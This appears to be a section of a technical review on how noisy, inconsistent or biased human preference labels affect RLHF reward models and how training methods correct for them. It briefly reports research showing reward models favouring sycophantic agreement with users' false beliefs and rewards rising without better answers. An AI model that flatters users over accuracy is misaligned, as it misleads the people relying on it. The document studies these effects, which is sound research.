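Suppose a rater's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 400, while random sets of the same rater's scores have an average variance of 800. The ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the rater has a fairly settled view of privacy. A ratio near 1 would mean that the scores vary about as much on privacy prompts as they do in random sets.

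A high ratio can also result from careful rating, though. A privacy theme might include a question about what data schools keep and a request for help with stalking someone. A rater who gives the first a 5 and the second a 95 is making a sensible distinction, but the high variance would make them count as less consistent than a rater who gives both an 80.

The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, which classified each prompt as harmful or not by majority vote, with a threshold of 50. The 18.6% comes from comparing panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half. This filter discards half the raters, which is much more drastic than removing a few bad ones. Compared with the full pool, panels from the more consistent half gave different verdicts on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

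The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and across all raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, so it won't average out like random noise. Because of this correlation, filtering raters for consistency selects stricter ones, but we can't tell whether their verdicts are right because nobody has established the correct verdict for these prompts.

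The researchers also have not shown that filtering improves a trained model. They did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call the effect of filtering or weighting on reward models an open question.

### Could it just be inattention?

A simpler explanation is that bored raters click carelessly. If so, better instructions and stricter screening would solve most of the problem, and we wouldn't need to assume that raters lack stable preferences.

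Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. They add that it varies with the wording and type of content, which wouldn't happen if it were only random error. They also found that age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

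These replies are evidence against the idea that a few careless people cause the problem, but weaker evidence against the idea that everyone is careless sometimes. A person can pass an attention check and lose concentration ten items later. Attention may also depend on content, since few people will think hard about how to score "Hello". Even the researchers think the measurement artifacts among the 44 cases look like inattention.

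A developer could investigate this by repeating some of each rater's items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of them, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Raters who change their answers on obvious items are probably careless, while raters who do so only on difficult items may not have a settled preference.

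### Secretly swapped choices

A different test is to change a person's choice and see whether they notice. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and they often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

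In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to human feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. After some choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or indicate whether this one had been A or B.

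Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs. One participant chose an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Language models sorted the 200 written reasons, and Wu checked the results:

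| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fits the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fits the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people missed. The study counted participants as not noticing a swap if they criticized the displayed answer but didn't report that it had been changed. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed at the time without saying so.

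A missed swap is also weak evidence about the original choice. Participants made that choice with both answers in front of them, and an ordinary rating platform would have recorded it then. They may have missed the swap because they forgot the wording of an unfamiliar text, skimmed the next page or trusted the website. About a third of the reasons they gave still fit the original choice, which suggests that those participants remembered what they had liked about it. Wu would have needed to show participants the same pairs again to find out whether their choices were stable, and the paper lists this as future work.

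The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about preferences. After a fifth of the swaps, participants gave reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. This adds to the doubts about written reasons like those in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This suggests that many of the choices were close, but it can't show that anyone changed their mind, because it compares different people. The paper also includes experiments on LLM judges and on reward models trained with deliberately corrupted labels.

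### Ratings that contradict comparisons

If people construct preferences while answering, the format of the question should affect their answers. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people sometimes choose one option over another but assign the rejected option a higher value when they judge each separately.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for similar conflicts in human feedback. People rated single answers from 1 to 7, and people also compared pairs of the same answers, with a tie allowed. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, then checked whether the two formats agreed. They report a conflict on 58% of human judgements, although their detailed results for 500 pairs add up to slightly more:

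| Result from ratings and from comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% |
| Tie in both | 13% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Most of the conflicts involve a tie, partly because raters using a seven-point scale often give two answers the same score even when they would prefer one in a side-by-side comparison. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs.

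To measure agreement between people, Bansal and colleagues counted a tie against a win as half an agreement, as *GDPval* did. By that rule, one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule applied to the table gives 27.3 + 13.3 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons, which is about as high as the agreement between people using the same format.

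It's also unclear how much of the conflict occurs within individuals. In one example, the people who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who gave ratings marked it down for being dense. The conflict therefore reflects differences between people as well as between feedback formats.

Even so, the feedback format can change which model looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that a language model wrote to each prompt. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks beat a reference model's answers 45% of the time, and the ratings-trained model's picks did so 39% of the time. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model came out slightly ahead.

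### The people who do the rating

Whether raters have a preference to report also depends on how much time and interest they bring to the job. *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), an article on the news site Nieman Lab, describes the work of Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California. On a platform called Outlier, she used a rubric to score answers from real, anonymized chats with products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI. The work mostly came in 30-minute blocks, and most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour.

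*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors doing similar work on ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. Under the instruction guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two careful contractors could easily disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, and their written summaries can show whether they understood the request differently.

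A week later, a second 404 Media report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), described contractors who had let AI do some of their work. Two of three contractors on OpenAI projects said that companies had dismissed people for this. One contractor admitted to using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost," and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. OpenAI declined to comment.

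Nobody has published figures on how common this is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and an internal document indicates that some projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid the use of AI-detection tools on the grounds that they are unreliable.

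Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A few raters like this would be hard to spot from agreement rates. If one label in ten were a coin toss, and the other labels agreed with each other 73% of the time, overall agreement would fall only to about 69%.

Repeating questions would catch the rater who chooses at random, but it could miss the other two. A rater who reliably picks the worst answer is consistent, and so is one who pastes every pair into a chatbot that tends to make the same choice each time.

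## What does noisy feedback do to the model trained on it?

A contractor who picks answers at random adds errors that favour no particular kind of answer, and these mostly weaken what a model learns from its raters. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can teach the model the opposite of what the raters want. A contractor who pastes every pair into a chatbot can add such errors, because the labels then reflect the chatbot's biases.

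### Random flips shrink the score gap

Suppose a share s of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, and each label then flips with probability e, through a misclick or a lapse of attention. A label can favour A because the rater prefers A and the label didn't flip, or because the rater prefers B and it did:

observed share for A = (1 − e)s + e(1 − s) = e + (1 − 2e)s

If A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model gives s = 88%. With a flip rate of 20%, the observed share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 73%. The reward model fits the observed share, so it learns a gap of log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1 point.

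| Flip rate | Labels favouring A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.3 |

A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half, but by less and less.

Large gaps shrink the most. At a flip rate of 20%, however good A is, it can't get more than 80% of the labels, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.4. A true gap of 5 shrinks to just under 1.4, while a true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. The reward model therefore underestimates how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

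The language model then moves less towards the preferred answer. In the wine stain example, the gap of 1.0 raised the share of short answers from 30% to 76%. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap would shrink to 0.57 and the share would reach only 57%. The developer could get back to 76% by lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.5 to about 0.28. Developers usually tune β by trial and error, so they might make this correction without knowing that the labels were noisy.

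Tuning β can't replace the lost information. For two answers of similar quality, the number of labels needed to tell which is better grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. A flip rate of 20% requires 2.8 times as many labels as no flipping, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

### Errors that lean one way

The calculation changes if the errors all favour the same answer. Suppose some raters who would prefer the shorter answer on reflection choose the longer one because it looks thorough, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Each wrong label then moves a vote from the shorter answer to the longer one. If s is the share of raters who would prefer the shorter answer on reflection, the order reverses once the share of wrong labels exceeds s − 0.5. That threshold is 23% of all labels when s is 73%, and 5% when s is 55%.

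When raters share a bias that leads them to rank responses in the wrong order, more labels only increase the reward model's confidence in that order, and measuring agreement between raters doesn't reveal the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters may develop such a bias from working under the same conditions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such bias. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers considered cases where the user holds a false belief and raters choose between an answer that affirms the belief and one that corrects it. They proved that a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly will favour agreement if the raters favour it on average, even with unlimited data.

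This is an average of log-odds, so strong preferences count for more. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons and the correcting answer 98% of the time in a tenth. Each of the nine contributes 0.41 in favour of agreement, but the tenth contributes 3.9 against it, slightly more than the nine combined.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement over correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

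The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer on the others. So the bias in the reward predicts how the model's answers will shift. The experiment doesn't show that raters caused the bias, because a reward model may also score a false answer highly when it lacks the relevant facts.

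### How performance falls as noise rises

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early test of how much noise harms a trained model. They needed labels that were correct by definition, so they treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, which the researchers labelled using those scores. They then corrupted some of the labels and trained the language model on the result with DPO. Finally, they used the reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model they had started with.

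Each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but made it worse at 50% noise. The flip calculation predicts a similar pattern, because the number of labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%.

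Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: labels flipped with equal probability on every pair, labels flipped more often on close pairs, and errors from adding random amounts to the scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three consistently favoured one kind of answer, so this conclusion doesn't extend to biases towards length or agreement.

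They also tried two remedies. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made things worse, which makes sense if noise has already weakened the signal. Discarding the pairs with the closest scores helped when errors were concentrated there, even when it removed over half the data, but not when flips were equally likely everywhere. The researchers identified the close pairs using scores from the large reward model, which served as ground truth that a real developer wouldn't have.

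*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a gentler decline when it trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 with some of the labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84% with clean labels to 80% with a quarter replaced and 76% with half replaced. A random label still favours the right answer nearly half the time, so replacing half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

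The same researchers tested what they call "systematic shift" noise, which moved labels one step along the rating scale, and accuracy barely changed. But labels were equally likely to move up or down, so this noise didn't bias the ratings in one direction either.

### When the usual test misses the damage

Those RewardBench figures measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer a higher score. In the same study that secretly swapped people's choices, Wu also tested whether pairwise accuracy reveals corrupted labels. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels.

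The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers fell by half at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly:

| Labels flipped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Random flips should shrink the gap without changing the order, as the calculation above shows, and a developer can compensate for a smaller gap with a lower β. Wu sees a shrinking gap with nearly unchanged accuracy as a hidden failure, but the reversals in the last column are more worrying. At a flip rate of 10%, the corrupted model reversed the order of 11% of test pairs while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.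 Some of these reversals might also occur between two training runs on clean labels.

The dataset was already noisy before Wu flipped any labels, but estimates of the noise vary widely. Wu estimates 10–15%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies about 25% if both groups were equally accurate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% and adds that real noise is concentrated on ambiguous prompts. If the true figure is 25%, flipping 16% of the labels brings the total to only 33%, because some flips correct existing errors.

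Flipping labels also made the reward models rely more on answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, which left no information in the labels, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random label errors can therefore produce a systematic bias in the model.

#### Flips on close pairs

Wu also compared two ways of flipping 30% of the labels. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, flipping the small-gap pairs reversed the order of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the large-gap pairs were flipped. This is troubling because raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

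The result is also surprising, because flipping the label on two nearly tied answers should do little harm when either label is about equally likely to be right. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to training, since a reward model changes little in response to pairs it already orders correctly. But if someone flips the label on a clear pair, the model's ordering is badly wrong by the new label, so the model should change a great deal.

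The result also seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that errors concentrated on close pairs were no worse than errors spread evenly. In their experiment, however, a close pair had at most an even chance of a wrong label, so the labels still tended to favor the better answer. Wu flipped every close pair, which taught the model a consistently reversed preference on such pairs. Tired or distracted raters would make errors more like those in Gao and colleagues' experiment, whereas raters who share a bias could make errors more like those in Wu's.

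#### A rising score without better answers

Wu used best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers to each, to test whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. Selection with an uncorrupted reward model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50%, where the corrupted reward model did no better than random selection.

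Meanwhile, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N. This would happen with any scoring method, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who sees the reward rise during training therefore can't conclude that the answers are improving, and needs a separate judgement of their quality.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the language model, so the experiment can't show what full RLHF would do with the same reward models. A 50% flip rate is also far higher than a developer would normally expect. The smaller losses at lower rates are more relevant, but the judge was trained on the same noisy dataset, so it measures agreement with the original labels better than it measures quality.

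### Pooling people who want different things

So far, every label that disagreed with the majority has counted as an error. But a reward model gets the same 73% whether raters flip a fifth of their labels or 27% of people have a different preference. If the disagreement is real, training on everyone's labels together effectively lets people vote on what the model learns.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training acts as a voting rule. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

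Suppose a company's chatbot can answer a complaint in a blunt, neutral or gushing tone. Of the raters, 55% rank the tones blunt, neutral, gushing, and 45% rank them neutral, gushing, blunt. If the alternatives are equally common, the scores are:

| Tone | Against blunt | Against neutral | Against gushing | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Neutral | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
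| Gushing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The neutral reply wins, even though most people prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics of the Borda rule object that it rewards blandness. The result also depends on which alternatives raters see. Without the gushing reply, the blunt one would have won.

#### How much can pooling cost?

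Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* whether pooled training at least satisfies people on average. They assume that each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (value of A − value of B)). The higher k is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have been twice as well off on average.

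Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons don't fully record how much people care. Take k = 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer's win rate is then 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%, or about 50%, so it looks no better than the rest. Yet its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many answers and each user makes one comparison, no training method can identify the special one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of any method is then at least:

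(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

The minimum distortion is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time, rather than scoring each answer. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this minimum, or 6.4 for k = 5.

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k when there is a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. In a version with k = 5, 97% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Against c, answer a wins 3.2% of the time and b wins 3.6%. If raters almost always compare a and b with c rather than with each other, b gets a higher score than a. Training then pushes the model towards b if the starting model almost never produces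 c and has to stay close to its old behaviour. If the model can produce c, the scores of a and b don't matter. The average user values b at 0.03 and a at 0.19, so the model pushed towards b delivers less than a sixth of the value it could have.

#### The reply

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss isn't inherent to RLHF. They analyzed RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a score can be, and traced the loss to a mismatch like the one in the example, where raters mostly saw an answer that the model hardly ever gave. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

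In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as k × B, where B is an upper bound on the mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the model's own output. If an answer is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, B must be at least log 100, or 4.6. If the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to k, which is optimal up to a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

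This suggests that developers can keep the mismatch small by asking raters to compare the current model's own answers. The mismatch may be larger if they reuse an old dataset of other models' answers.

All these results describe the worst case, and the loss on real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured it using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and trained several methods on the results. They then compared what each of six overlapping groups, such as parents or people who work from home, received with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group:

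| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning on everyone's comparisons | 1.28 |
| Serving the four coffees at random | 1.12 |
| Choosing coffees according to a person's groups | 1.08 |

The simulated drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes k infinite. In theory, distortion could then be unlimited. A distortion of 1.28 means a loss of about 22%, which is mild by comparison. But choosing between four coffees is much simpler than choosing between chatbot answers, and Brodkey and colleagues didn't test standard RLHF. Pooled training raised the average rating compared with serving coffees at random, but it left several of the groups worse off.

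## Can the training method correct for noisy labels?

A developer can partly correct for wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong. The simplest methods change the loss function and need only an estimate of how often labels are flipped. Others estimate which pairs or raters are unreliable, which requires more data and stronger assumptions about where the errors come from.

### One flip rate for every pair

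Suppose every label flips with the same probability e, and the developer knows e. Let L(stated) be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and L(reversed) the loss for the opposite label. Two modified losses combine them:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × L(stated) + e × L(reversed)

robust loss = ((1 − e) × L(stated) − e × L(reversed)) / (1 − 2e)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proposes the robust loss and credits the smoothed loss to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell.

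The smoothed loss prevents overconfidence. When a pair has only one label, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the score gap, whereas the smoothed loss with e = 0.2 is lowest at a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. But smoothing doesn't reverse the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of labels shrank a true gap of 2 to a fitted gap of 1, and smoothing would shrink it further, to about 0.6.

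The robust loss does reverse the effect, on average. With e = 0.2, it gives the stated label a weight of 0.8 / 0.6 = 4/3 and the reversed label a weight of −0.2 / 0.6 = −1/3. Take a pair where A is truly better, and write L(A) and L(B) for the losses under each label. The label is right 80% of the time, so the expected loss is:

0.8 × (4/3 L(A) − 1/3 L(B)) + 0.2 × (4/3 L(B) − 1/3 L(A))

The L(A) terms add up to 16/15 − 1/15 = 1, and the L(B) terms cancel. What remains is L(A), the loss on a clean label. If the model currently scores A one point above B, the numbers are:

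| Loss | Label right (80%) | Label flipped (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.31 | – | 0.31 |
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| Smoothed, noisy labels | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Robust, noisy labels | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

The robust loss varies more from label to label, so it needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data, the same factor that applied to telling two similar answers apart.

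They tested the robust loss by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the source of true preferences. With 40% of labels flipped, the average score out of 1 was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for the smoothed loss and 0.99 for the robust loss, which matched training on clean labels. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model instead. The scores were then 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

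The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which has real noise and an unknown flip rate. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the robust loss improved its win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. The researchers tried four values of e and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels, but those labels are also noisy.

The weak point is choosing the flip rate e, because developers can't determine it from votes alone. If 73% of labels favour A, the true gap could be 1 with no flips or 2 with a flip rate of 20%. A developer who assumes 20% when there are no flips will therefore double the gap. If more than 80% of labels favour A, the robust loss with e = 0.2 has no minimum, so training can widen the gap indefinitely.

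*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* sets the stricter standard that training should produce the same model even when label noise is severe. It proves that no earlier alignment loss meets this standard and introduces Hölder-DPO, which does. Robust DPO does not meet it because its errors cancel only on average, so they may not cancel in a real, finite dataset.

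### Flips that depend on the pair

Raters are more likely to slip on two long, similar answers than on an obvious choice, so a single flip rate is unrealistic. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability ε. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded label without flips, their loss is:

loss = −log((1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p))

At ε = 0 this is ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect on training, and above 0.5 training favours the answer the rater rejected.

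A small second model, the flip model, predicts ε from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the language model, and their current scores. Training alternates between the flip model and the language model, but the flip model has to start first. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with this early start and 77–85% without it.

Xu and colleagues flipped labels in a dataset called UltraFeedback and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them. An LLM judge then compared its answers with those of the model before preference training. The win rates were:

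| Flips added | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed | Robust | Flipping-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| 20% | 56% | 66% | 55% | 67% |
| 40% | 64% | 67% | 58% | 70% |

Ordinary DPO did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, so differences of a few points in this table may mean little. The method had a clearer advantage at predicting which answer raters preferred. With 40% of labels flipped, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 48–54% for the other methods. On a second dataset with the same share of flipped labels, its win rate was 79%, compared with 54% for the next-best method.

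These tests suited the method because the added errors followed a fixed rule that it could learn. The researchers predicted each pair's flip probability with a model of the same form as their flip model, then flipped the labels of exactly those pairs above 0.8. When they added no flips, so that the only noise was what the datasets already contained, the win rate hardly changed.

One proof shows that training recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and another shows that the flip model converges quickly if the preferences are right, but in practice the developer knows neither. The features also don't record which answer the label favours, so the flip probability is the same whether the rater picked the longer answer or the shorter one. The method therefore can't represent raters who wrongly pick long answers but never wrongly pick short ones, and one-sided errors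 like these can reverse a reward model's ranking.

### Errors that depend on the rater

If several people label each pair, a developer can estimate who is reliable without knowing any correct answers. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each pair by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match the guesses.
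3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy each label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 45. Ann is the odd one out on 13, and Ben and Cy on 21 each. Ann therefore matches the majority on 87 pairs, and Ben and Cy on 79 each.

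Now take a pair where only Ann chose A. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, and each rater is equally accurate either way, the odds that A is better are:

(0.87 / 0.13) / ((0.79 / 0.21) × (0.79 / 0.21)) = 6.7 / 14.2 = 0.47

That gives Ann's answer a probability of 32%, so Ben and Cy's answer still wins. But the 13 pairs on which Ann disagreed with both of them no longer count fully against her or in their favour. When step 2 runs again, the estimated accuracy drops to 74% for Ben and Cy and to 85% for Ann. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for Ann and 70% for the other two. The odds for Ann's answer are then 9 / (2.33 × 2.33) = 1.65, a probability of 62%, so the method chooses her answer over the majority's.

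Ann agrees with Ben on 66 pairs and with Cy on 66, but Ben and Cy agree on only 58. One good rater and two weaker ones would produce this pattern. If the estimates are right, switching from majority vote to this method raises the share of correct labels from 87% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cy both always picked the longer answer, they would agree on every pair. The method would score both as perfect and treat Ann as wrong whenever she disagreed with them.

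Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference pairs with three possible labels (A, B and tie). For each rater, they estimate how often the rater gives each label when each is true. These estimates can distinguish a rater who guesses from one who chooses ties to avoid committing. They drop pairs whose most probable label is a tie, then give the rest more weight in DPO when reliable raters agree. With their standard setting and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

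They trained Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and compared its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test. The win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3%. On a harder test, Arena-Hard, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5 7B, trained with a variant of DPO, gained the most on MultiPref. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 16 points before the adjustment for length and by 7 points after it. A few results got slightly worse.

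Most of the improvement came from estimating the labels. With the weighting alone, the adjusted win rate was 35.8%, barely above ordinary DPO. The estimation step also raised the share of MultiPref pairs classified as ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs. Just discarding the pairs that raters felt least confident about achieved about half of the full method's gain, raising the Arena-Hard result to 45.2%.

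The method needs many labels from each rater. Most of the MultiPref raters with very low reliability scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label in each record as coming from one rater, the second from another, and so on. About 1,000 people labelled that dataset, so each of these six "raters" combines many people. The method still improved most results on HelpSteer2, but it couldn't have done so by identifying which people were careless.

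### Cleaning the data with other models

Most public datasets have one label per pair, which rules out comparing raters. A developer can instead ask other models which labels look wrong.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, scored Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs with eight high-ranking public reward models. For 7% of pairs, all eight contradicted the human label. For another 19%, five to seven did. In one pair, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The annotator chose an answer that suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggests a bed and toys.

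To find out why models and labels disagreed, the researchers had three people relabel 160 pairs, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad", and explain each choice. They then classified the causes in two sets of problem cases:

| Cause | New annotators and all eight models contradicted the label | New annotators disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Original rater made a mistake | 64% | 2% |
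| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 28% |
| Annotators valued different qualities | 6% | 29% |
| Annotators set the bar at different heights | 6% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 0% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 4% |

Their method, source-aware cleaning, flips labels that all eight models contradict. It also removes 31% of the harmlessness data, the pairs whose label only one to three models support, because both answers in these pairs are often bad. It keeps the remaining pairs, including most of those on which people's tastes differ.

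On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data 77% of the time. This figure counts ties as successes, so it overstates the gain. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the data, and cleaning had removed many of the pairs that are hardest to predict.

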